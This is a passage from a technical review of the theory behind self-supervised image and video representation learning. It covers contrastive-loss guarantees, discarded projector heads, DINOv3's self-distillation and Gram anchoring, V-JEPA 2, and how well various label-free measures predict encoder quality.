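Wang and colleagues prove that the term cannot simply be dropped. They place the members of each class in opposite pairs, at $v$ and $-v$, with different pairs perpendicular to each other. With one negative and ten classes, 500 dimensions are enough to bring the contrastive loss within 0.01 of its minimum. But every class mean is zero, so the mean classifier cannot tell the classes apart. A linear probe without an intercept classifies at most one member of each pair correctly.

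The discrepancy also includes variation that the probe can ignore. In the face model, an encoder that outputs only the smiling feature has a discrepancy of 0.09 for detecting smiles. Adding the glasses feature raises it to 0.83, because faces with and without glasses now lie on either side of the class mean. An encoder that serves many tasks will therefore tend to have a large discrepancy for each of them, just as Luthra and colleagues' global variance ratio is large when the directional one is small.

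The discrepancy is defined using the class means, so computing it requires labels. A theorem that holds "without assumptions" for every encoder replaces the missing assumption with a dependence on the discrepancy, which unlabelled training does not control. The discrepancy is at most the average distance between positive pairs plus the within-class spread, and contrastive training directly reduces only the distance.

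Wang and colleagues try to reduce the spread without labels by penalising distances between nearby representations, even when the images belong to different classes. On ImageNet-100, a small weight on this penalty raised probe accuracy from 81.1% to 81.4%, a gain about as large as the variation between runs. On CIFAR-100, the largest weight lowered accuracy from 77.3% to 65.9%.

### The discarded projector

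Almost all the theorems on joint embedding describe the vector the loss is applied to, while engineers discard the projector and probe the representation before it. *Radial Basis Function Networks as Projection Heads in Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) reports that, in the original SimCLR experiments, a linear probe did much better on the projector's input than on its output.

A guarantee for the projector's output carries over to the representation if the projector is linear, but not in general if it is nonlinear. The same is true of the decoder in a masked autoencoder.

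Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, explains why discarding the projector helps. Suppose the alterations change colour, and the downstream task is to tell cat breeds apart by coat colour. The loss penalises embeddings that change with colour, but the representation can still have one coordinate for shape and one for colour if the projector passes on only the shape. A probe on the representation can then recover the coat colour. Chaudhry proves that training for invariance makes the projector insensitive along the directions in which the alterations move the representation. The analysis assumes a smooth projector that adapts faster than the encoder. It does not bound the downstream error, and the loss does not force the encoder to keep the colour.

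*On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning* (Manna, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) traces dimensional collapse mainly to the last layer before the loss. If the network has a projector, that layer is discarded after training. Regularising only the last layer's weights improved SimCLR's accuracy on ImageNet-100 by more than a point. The theory treats the last layers as linear and leaves out normalisation and skip connections, although the experiments use complete networks.

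### DINOv3 and V-JEPA 2

DINOv3 is Meta's largest self-supervised image model, with about 7 billion parameters. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2026), in *DINOv3*, report that a single frozen copy reaches leading results on object detection and image segmentation. Its main loss is self-distillation over a list of prototypes, which are learned reference categories. Fu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception*, write the image-level part as

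$$\mathcal L_{\text{DINO}}=-\,p_{\text{teacher}}(x)^\top\log p_{\text{student}}(x^+).$$

Each $p$ is a softmax over the prototypes. The teacher's weights are a slow moving average of the student's, as in BYOL, and its lower temperature makes its distribution sharper. If two prototypes score 1 and 0.9, a temperature of 0.05 gives the first a probability of 88%, while a temperature of 0.1 gives 73%. A network that assigned every input to the same prototype with probability 1 would have zero loss, so DINOv3 also balances the teacher's assignments across prototypes.

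Meta trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of video to predict the representations of hidden regions. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a further stage in which 62 hours of robot video were enough for the model to plan simple manipulations in new environments. The table matches the parts of both systems with the closest results.

| Component | Closest result | What the result does not cover |
|---|---|---|
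| DINOv3: image-level self-distillation | Ponce and colleagues, on avoiding collapse | Prototypes, balancing, any link to labels |
| DINOv3: predicting the teacher's output at hidden patches | Lee and colleagues, on predicting a hidden part | A target that changes during training |
| DINOv3: a term that spreads embeddings within a batch | Wang and Isola, on uniformity | Downstream error |
| DINOv3: Gram anchoring | None | – |
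| V-JEPA 2: predicting hidden video regions | Klindt and colleagues; Mikulasch and Zenke | A slowly updated teacher in place of an explicit term against collapse |
| V-JEPA 2: planning with robot data | None | – |

So no theorem in the report's first table gives a downstream guarantee for either system, and two components have no related result.

Gram anchoring exists because of a problem that the theory does not describe. When Siméoni and colleagues trained their largest models for longer, image classification kept improving, but segmentation, which needs a label for every patch, got worse after about 200,000 steps. The similarities between patches had become noisy. Gram anchoring adds the penalty

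$$\mathcal L_{\text{Gram}}=\big\|X_SX_S^\top-X_GX_G^\top\big\|^2,$$

where the rows of $X_S$ are the student's patch features for one image, scaled to length one, and those of $X_G$ come from an earlier checkpoint. The features can rotate freely as long as their similarities stay the same. Segmentation improved within 10,000 steps.

The guarantees for frozen representations concern one label per input and an encoder at or near the minimum of its loss, so they cannot explain why further training helps one downstream task and harms another. The same happens in video, where *Human-JEPA* (2026) found that continued pretraining ruined dense features because the training targets drifted. Gram anchoring does not remedy this consistently. In *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), anchoring to a DINO checkpoint substantially improved the matching of corresponding patches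 in a Base Vision Transformer, but in a Large one it mainly made patch appearance easier to decode from the deep layers.

The choice of mask also matters for dense tasks such as depth estimation. Fu and colleagues use the teacher network to find object boundaries and always mask the patches that contain them. Their 1-billion-parameter model estimated indoor depth more accurately than the 7-billion-parameter DINOv3. The theories of masked pretraining assume instead that the mask is random and independent of the image.

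Among the reconstruction guarantees, only that of Pan and colleagues covers fine-tuning, in which the encoder continues to learn from labels. The need for fine-tuning varies. *SIGMA* (2026) found that frozen vision models often do poorly at object detection, whereas Siméoni and colleagues' frozen DINOv3 outperformed specialised fine-tuned systems. Their detector adds a large trained decoder to the frozen features, so its success does not show that a linear probe would do as well.

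### Predicting accuracy across models

A vacuous bound could still be useful if its terms ranked encoders correctly. Huang and colleagues found that downstream accuracy correlates strongly with how closely the alterations bring together the views of a class. This supports their theory's account of alterations, but this closeness cannot rank two encoders trained on the same views, because it is a property of the alterations.

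The best label-free predictors of encoder quality so far are LeJEPA's training loss and Wang and Isola's alignment and uniformity, but both results compare networks trained with closely related objectives. Reconstruction error predicted quality poorly in Ghandikota's study, as did rank in Santoso and colleagues' text experiment.

Luthra and colleagues' captured share also tracks few-shot error, but an engineer who can compute it already has the labels needed to fit a probe. A comparable test of the conductance and label-error terms in the spectral theorem would require estimating them on the population of views for many encoders and alterations.
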